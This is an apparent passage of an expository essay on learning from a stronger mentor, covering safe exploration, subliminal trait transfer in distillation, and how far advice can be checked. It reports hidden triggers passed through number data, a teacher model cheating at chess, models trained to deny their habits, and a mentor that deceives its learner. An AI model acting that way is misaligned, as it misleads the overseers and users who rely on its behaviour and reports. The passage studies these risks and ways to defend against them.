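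Suppose the designer records a crossing by either agent as the same action, "cross". Kosoy's proof then fails at the step from "the mentor might take this action" to "this action is safe". One crossing by the mentor rules out every hypothesis in which the mentor never crosses, so "cross" passes the safety check and the learner may walk onto the ice. The calculation does not use the 1.5 per cent figure, because the method assumes the mentor is safe rather than estimating its safety from data.

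Cohen and Hutter's proofs require the true world to be among the learner's models. Each model predicts what happens next from the history and the action, regardless of who acted. A world with ice that holds one agent but not the other fits none of these models, so it has probability zero and the safety bound does not apply.

In the method of Plaut and colleagues, the problem is that μ also does not depend on who acts. Once the mentor has crossed from a given spot, the distance to that situation is zero, so the learner treats crossing there as familiar. Asking the mentor at every step would not help, because the mentor would keep demonstrating the same action.

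The designer could instead record "mentor crosses" and "learner crosses" as separate actions. Cohen and Hutter's safety result can then still hold, because "learner crosses" has never been tried and a sufficiently pessimistic learner will probably not be the first to try it. But their performance proof fails, because it assumes that the learner's policy has at least as high a worst-case value as following the mentor for a while, which holds only if the learner can carry out the mentor's actions. If the task is to deliver parcels across the lake, the learner may never stop asking the mentor to carry them. Kosoy's learner would also stay safe but might never become self-sufficient, since it could never see the mentor take the action "learner crosses".

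### Trials, margins and better questions

The learner could test the ice where the water is only ankle-deep. Researchers have proved guarantees for *recoverable* trials of this kind. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) requires every exploratory plan to stay safe and end in a known safe set under every model of the dynamics that is still plausible. *ActSafe* (2024) proves that its learner stays safe in every training episode and eventually performs almost as well as possible within the region it can safely reach. But that region may not include the far side of the lake. If the ice over deep water might break at the first step, the safety requirement forbids the step, and a successful test in the shallows helps only if the ice is equally strong further out.

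These methods also need a starting point that is safe for the learner, which the light mentor's crossings do not provide. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) comes closer to the mentor's case because its method, SOOPER, starts with a policy trained under different dynamics and keeps learning under the true ones. It transferred safely in tests on five tasks, and the paper also reports safe exploration on real hardware.

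A learner can compensate for a difference of known size by adding a margin. Suppose the load ice can bear is proportional to the square of its thickness. The learner is 1.8 times as heavy as the mentor, so it needs ice √1.8, or about 1.34, times as thick. If the mentor made all 200 crossings on 10 centimetres of ice, the learner could treat 13.4 centimetres as equally safe. The 1.5 per cent limit would then apply to the learner too, but only if the scaling rule was right.

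*Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) proves a version of this for policies trained in a simplified model and used in the full system. A bound on the mismatch gives a bound on the chance of breaking a safety limit within a fixed number of steps, and the designer can compensate by setting a stricter limit in the simplified model. The methods for asking a mentor have no matching theorem, but the effect of a mismatch is easy to calculate. If each action is at most δ riskier for the learner than for the mentor, the total shortfall in the method of Plaut and colleagues increases by at most δT over T steps. This bound grows with time, so a fixed margin of error protects the learner only for a limited period. With δ at 0.0001, the increase could reach 1 after 10,000 steps, which leaves no useful guarantee.

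The learner could also ask the mentor what an agent of the learner's weight should do. The proofs of Kosoy and of Plaut and colleagues cover this if the mentor's answers meet the proofs' assumptions for the learner's body. The learner's weight becomes part of the situation, so a crossing at 50 kilograms no longer counts as close to one at 90. This is only a proposal, and the mentor may not be able to give such answers. It can infer no more about a heavier walker from its 200 crossings than the learner can, and a mentor with bad aims could give a dangerous answer on purpose.

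If the mentor's answers are unreliable, the learner might learn to correct them. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) proves a regret bound for a learner that buys expert answers and learns how to respond to them. But the bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so it limits the average loss without ruling out a single fatal mistake.

A mentor that doesn't know should be able to say so, and the learner then needs something safe to do. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study a learner that has no mentor but can always abstain for a reward of zero. Acting may bring an unlimited loss. They prove sublinear regret when situations come from a fixed distribution, and two negative results about what caution can achieve. At the lake, the learner can abstain by staying on the bank, but a car in the middle of a motorway may have no equally safe way to do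 nothing.

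## When the stronger mentor may not be trustworthy

A learner that asks for help before a dangerous step relies on its mentor being well-intentioned as well as skilled. So does a learner that copies its mentor, because it may pick up the mentor's aims and prejudices along with the mentor's abilities. The argument that an accurate imitator would be safe may not apply here, because it concerns imitators of people, and the mentor may be another AI system.

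Some unwanted traits appear after ordinary distillation. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares models distilled from a reasoning teacher with instruction-trained models. On harmless prompts, the distilled models gave stereotyped answers 10.5 per cent of the time, compared with 4.9 per cent for the instruction-trained models. The distilled models did better on one privacy test, leaking private information 5.1 per cent of the time, compared with 22.4 per cent. We can't tell from this comparison alone whether the stereotypes came from the teacher or from the extra training.

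A developer can look for stereotypes in the teacher's text and remove them, but a student can also acquire a trait from text unrelated to that trait.

### Traits in lists of numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues named this effect *subliminal learning*, and *Nature* published their work in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and thought about them all the time, then had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never saw the instruction about cats, but it sometimes answered "cat" when they asked for its favourite animal.

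The size of the effect varied greatly and depended heavily on the *system prompt*, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. With wolves as the favourite, a version of the open model Qwen named them 8.9 per cent of the time before training and, in the best case, 50.4 per cent after it. The same student named wolves only 12.9 per cent of the time without the prompt it had seen in training. Another student, trained with a prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT, named wolves 97.9 per cent of the time with that prompt but 0.9 per cent with Qwen's usual one, so an auditor who used only the usual prompt would have missed the preference.

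The effect also depended on *LoRA*, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute than training all the weights because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. Transfer was strongest when the correction was of intermediate complexity, and it disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found subliminal learning in a small model after training all of its weights, so Nief and colleagues' conclusion that it is a by-product of LoRA is too strong.

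The numbers can carry a preference in more than one way. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. In Pythia models, this kept between 40 and 92 per cent of the transfer, so much of the signal lay in how often each number appeared, but in OLMo models it kept only 5 to 36 per cent. Cloud's group had found that shuffling the numbers across answers removed most of the effect in a larger model, which suggests that their order mattered in that model.

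### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as showing that one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs, whatever they are about, moves the student towards the teacher.

A simplified derivation shows why. Suppose that acquiring the trait changed the teacher's weights by a small amount d. On a given input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is the matrix of slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. A training step of size η that reduces half the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd. To see whether this change points the same way as the teacher's, multiply the two:

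d · ηJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction. It is zero only if the trait did not change the teacher's output on that input.

A simple example is a model with two weights, whose output is the first weight times the first input feature plus the second weight times the second. Both weights start at 0, and the trait raises the teacher's second weight to 1. An animal question has features (0, 1) and a number prompt has features (1, 0.1), so the teacher's output on the number prompt is 0.1. A student trained to match that output ends with weights of about (0.099, 0.0099). Its answer to the animal question moves about a hundredth as far as the teacher's did, although it has never seen such a question. If a different student represented the number prompt as (1, −0.1), training it to match the same output would move its answer to the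 animal question in the opposite direction.

The theorem covers a single step from shared weights, and it gives the direction the student will move but not how far. Fine-tuning takes many steps. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) presents evidence that the two directions can stay aligned beyond the first step, based on a small network trained on handwritten digits. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation similar to the two-weight example, namely that teacher and student must link traits to changes in the numbers through the same internal structures.

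Later experiments conflict on whether the shared start is necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. For example, a Qwen student trained by a tiger-loving OLMo teacher named tigers 2.6 per cent of the time, down from 8.4. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports weak transfer from Qwen to Llama. After training on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model, a Llama student named cats in a few per cent of its answers, up from none in 1,000, while a Qwen student did so in 57 to 80 per cent.

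Tang and colleagues ran the most systematic test, training thousands of students with different settings and comparing them with control students whose teachers had no added preference. The table shows how many students exceeded every control and the median rise, in percentage points, in the probability those students gave to the animal.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
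|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared start makes the effect far stronger, but it isn't necessary, since every row is well above chance. Most of these models were small, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after the students had trained so long that they got worse at language.

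Results differ when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. In on-policy distillation, Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and teachers built from the student's own base model had no consistent advantage. The lesson was less hidden, though, because the teacher's probabilities included animal names even though the text mentioned no animals. In a related test, removing those names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer. Transfer between model families also seems to happen more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers.

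### Skills, triggers and harmful advice

A one-line instruction can give a model a fondness for wolves, which is harmless. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether more complicated traits also transfer from teacher to student. They trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. In their best set-up, the student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent, and no instruction they tried produced a similar gain. A student from another model family gained nothing from the teacher's answers, although it learned to count well when taught directly.

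The researchers also trained teachers to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. Students that learned from these teachers' number sequences answered in French for 23.5 per cent of those prompts and for none of the others, so a tester who used only men's names would have missed the behaviour. In a third experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game that a player could win only by cheating. Its students cheated in 58.3 per cent of games after training on its numbers, compared with 10.9 per cent for the untrained model and at most 7.3 per cent for students of teachers that had not learned to cheat.

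These students mostly learned from the teacher's probabilities. Learning the French rule from text alone took 50 times as much data, and the rate peaked at only 17 per cent. Dubiński and colleagues present the results as proof that such transfer can happen, not as an estimate of how often it happens in commercial training.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied harmful behaviour more directly. They fine-tuned teachers on narrow sets of bad answers, such as dangerous medical advice, which made the teachers give harmful answers on other subjects too. Students with the same starting weights then learned from these teachers on harmless prompts. The researchers filtered harmful answers out of the teachers' text. In on-policy distillation, filtering the students' own text made no difference. The table shows the percentage of answers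 from Llama-based students that an AI judge rated coherent but harmful.

| How the student learned | General prompts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| Student's text, scored by the teacher | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| Teacher's text and probabilities | 71.5 | 31.8 |

The teachers gave harmful answers 83.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 6.7 per cent for the original model. Students picked up much less harmful behaviour from maths problems, even though there were more than six times as many of them. But students trained on the dataset's own correct solutions, for which the teacher supplied only probabilities, still gave harmful answers 21.8 per cent of the time.

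Another comparison separated the teacher's influence from the text's. One teacher had learned to give bad medical instruction and another to write bad summaries about sport. When the medical teacher supplied the probabilities for text that the sports teacher had written, the student's average rate of harmful answers was 51.7 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent when the roles were reversed. The student's behaviour depended much more on which model supervised it than on which wrote the text. Well-behaved teachers also restored harmful students almost to normal.

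### Detecting and blocking unwanted traits

Developers can test for a trait they already suspect, but Egan and colleagues look for traits that nobody has named. They fine-tune copies of one model on different kinds of data from the same teacher, such as code, summaries and lists of minerals, and record how each run changes the weights. They assume that the trait contributes about equally to every change, whereas useful skills contribute more to some than to others. They estimate the trait's direction as S⁻¹Δ̄, scaled to length 1, where Δ̄ is the average change and S is the covariance matrix, which records how the changes vary between runs.

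Suppose the trait contributes 0.9, 1.1, 1.1 and 0.9 to four changes, and a skill contributes 2, 4, 8 and 10. The average contribution is 6 for the skill and 1 for the trait, so the average change points mostly towards the skill. The variances are 10 for the skill and 0.01 for the trait. Dividing each average by its variance gives 0.6 for the skill and 100 for the trait, so the estimate now points almost entirely towards the trait.

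Egan and colleagues estimated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from a student trained on a tenth. This suppressed the student's preference for the teacher's favourite animal with little loss of performance. Pushing the weights far along the same direction made the student mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which would reveal the trait to someone who didn't know what to look for. But they used only one model, and the same instruction gave the teacher its preference in every task, so the tests met the main assumption by design. They argue that a trait that transfers unevenly is less of a threat because the student will not inherit it reliably, but such a trait is still dangerous if the behaviour needs to happen only once to do serious damage.

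A student may also be able to describe what it has picked up. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) used 14 models that other researchers had trained to have odd habits and deny them. When asked directly, these models admitted their habits 22 per cent of the time on average. Students trained on their answers to ordinary requests admitted the habits 65 per cent of the time at the point in training when this rate was highest. One teacher became more cheerful as a conversation went on. Its student described this habit in over 80 per cent of its answers, although the student's training data contained only single exchanges, in which the habit could not appear.

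This makes distillation a possible way to investigate a mentor, but it worked poorly under other conditions. Smaller students built from a different starting model admitted the habits only 18 per cent of the time, less often than their teachers. When the teachers had been trained to deny their habits by another method, their students admitted them 7 per cent of the time. A student's failure to admit a habit is therefore weak evidence that its teacher doesn't have it.

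Prasanna and colleagues also looked for ways to pass on mathematical skill without an animal preference, using a Qwen teacher and a Llama student.

| Change to the training data | Animal preference (%) | Maths score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 77 |
| Student rewords the prompts | 22 | 78 |
| Student rewords the answers in sections | 11 | 73 |
| Student rewords each answer as a whole | 5 | 53 |

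The best result came from repeating 1,000 examples 16 times instead of using 16,000 examples once. The preference fell to 2 per cent and the maths score held up. The student may have memorised particular wordings instead of absorbing what they had in common, but the researchers are unsure why the method worked and whether it would also work against harmful aims. Telling the student during training that it loved the animal, so that it had no need to learn the preference, also worked well, but the developer has to know the trait already.

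### What each kind of copying exposes

In all these experiments, the student learns to match a teacher's text or probabilities. The design of other kinds of imitation suggests that they expose the learner to a bad mentor in different ways. The comparison in the table is inferred from their design, not from experiments.

| What the learner takes from the mentor | How the mentor's aims could affect it |
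|---|---|
| Actions or text | It repeats behaviour that serves those aims, and may absorb traits the record never shows |
| Probabilities | The same, with more information about the mentor in every lesson |
| An inferred reward | It adopts the aims and pursues them with its own abilities |
| Answers to requests for help | The mentor can recommend a harmful action at a critical moment |
| Observed state changes | The mentor influences which changes it sees |

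Implicit imitation belongs in the last row. The learner judges every destination by its own rewards, so if the mentor walks to a place that only the mentor values, the learner learns the way there but has no reason to go. The learner also doesn't adjust its weights to match the mentor's outputs, which is the process the subliminal-learning theorem describes. This protection depends on the learner getting the right rewards from another source instead of inferring them from the mentor.

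The mentor can still mislead such a learner without faking anything. Suppose the learner's familiar route gets it to its goal 70 per cent of the time. Another route crosses a mountain pass, where the mentor owns an inn. Half of all days are calm, and the pass is open 90 per cent of the time on calm days and 10 per cent on stormy ones. The learner cannot measure the weather. The mentor tries the pass on 40 calm days and gets through on 36.

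The learner estimates its chance of crossing the pass at 90 per cent. Ignoring prior counts, the standard deviation of this estimate is 4.7 percentage points, so even a cautious estimate two standard deviations lower, 81 per cent, beats the familiar route. But if the learner switches to the pass and travels on any day, it will succeed only half the time. Every crossing really happened, and the learner judged each one by its own reward. The learner cannot infer bad intentions from the record, because an honest mentor who disliked storms would leave the same one.

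Price and Boutilier's feasibility test would eventually expose the problem, because the learner's own results on the pass would differ from the mentor's. But the learner would find this out only through failed crossings, and in a deadly storm the first failure might kill it. The learner could protect itself with less risk by choosing the days itself. If it picked 40 days at random, the chance of 36 or more successes would be about one in ten million, so a record that good would be meaningful evidence.

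Choosing the days protects the learner better against faked successes than against faked failures. A mentor cannot get through a blocked pass, so an observed success proves that the mentor could succeed that day. But it can turn back from an open pass or leave a better route out of its demonstrations. An implicit imitator is drawn to the places its mentor has shown it, so it may take a long time to find that route. Failures and omissions therefore deserve less weight than successes when the mentor may gain from deceiving the learner.

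### What a weaker learner can check

A learner can often check a result that it could not have produced. If a mentor says that 8,051 is 83 times 97, one multiplication confirms it, while finding the factors by trying each prime in turn takes 23 divisions. The gap grows quickly with larger numbers. The learner can also check a route on a grid by following it to see whether it reaches the goal.

It is much harder to check that nothing better exists, or that nothing will go wrong. Following an 18-move route shows that it works, but not that it is the shortest. In chess, a forced checkmate in five moves has to succeed against every defence. If the opponent has 30 possible replies to each of the first four moves, there are 30⁴, or 810,000, lines of play to check. A computer can check them all, but a human learner cannot. If only one line refuted the plan, a learner who tried 1,000 at random would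 have about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it. Some lessons cannot be checked in advance, such as advice whose effects appear only after years or a first step onto ice of unknown strength.

A correct lesson can still be harmful. The maths students in Askin and colleagues' experiment learned from only correct solutions, yet picked up some of their teacher's harmful behaviour. Checking the solutions could not have detected this, because the influence came through the probabilities.

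A teacher can influence a learner even through text alone. Suppose each problem has 1,024 equally good solutions that differ only in wording. The teacher's choice among them can carry up to 10 bits of information, so solutions to 10,000 problems can carry up to 100,000 bits, even if every solution passes a test of correctness. If the learner takes only the final answer and uses it to mark its own attempts, the teacher has no such choice on a problem with one right answer, although it may still choose the problems. However, a learner that never gets the right answer then has no successful attempt to learn from.

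### Whether to learn only what can be checked

A learner that accepts only checkable lessons doesn't have to judge the mentor's character. A correct factorisation, for example, is correct even if it comes from a liar. If the check is sound and the learner takes in only what it has checked, a wrong lesson wastes only the effort of checking it. The rule also protects against honest mistakes, which a weaker learner may be just as unable to recognise.

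The objection to following only advice the learner can verify is that it discards much of what makes a stronger mentor valuable. A learner that can find a factorisation by patient search only saves time by being told it. It has most to gain from advice that depends on long-range judgement, such as when to give up a queen or whether a treatment will still be working in ten years, but its own checks are weakest there. Refusing such advice can also do harm. A doctor who ignored every recommendation they could not verify would harm some patients.

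A learner can check more of its mentor's advice as its own skills improve. For example, a chess learner taught in stages can use each skill it masters to check longer plans. This will not help with facts that the learner's sensors cannot detect or outcomes it cannot wait for.

Another approach is to use checked lessons to decide how far to trust the rest. If 1 per cent of a mentor's lessons are bad, thoroughly checking 300 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad lesson. This works only if the learner chooses which lessons to check and the mentor cannot predict the choice. The learner can infer little about difficult lessons from a good record on easy ones, just as no number of prompts with men's names would have revealed the students that switched to French. Random checks also usually miss rare faults. If one lesson in 10,000 is bad, 300 checks have only a 3 per cent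 chance of finding one.

How much trust is enough depends on what a bad lesson could cost. If a good lesson gains the learner g and a bad one loses it L, an unchecked lesson is worth accepting on average when the probability that it is bad is below

g / (g + L)

With g at 1 and L at 9, the limit on bad lessons is 10 per cent. After 300 random checks without a fault, the learner can be 95 per cent confident that at most 1 per cent of the lessons are bad, so it can reasonably accept more of them unchecked. If L is 999, the limit is 0.1 per cent, and 300 checks are far too few. A hostile mentor would put its bad lessons where they do the most damage, so an average over all its lessons would understate the risk in the important ones. To accept those unchecked, the learner would need about 3,000 clean checks drawn from the high-stakes lessons, which are often the hardest to check.
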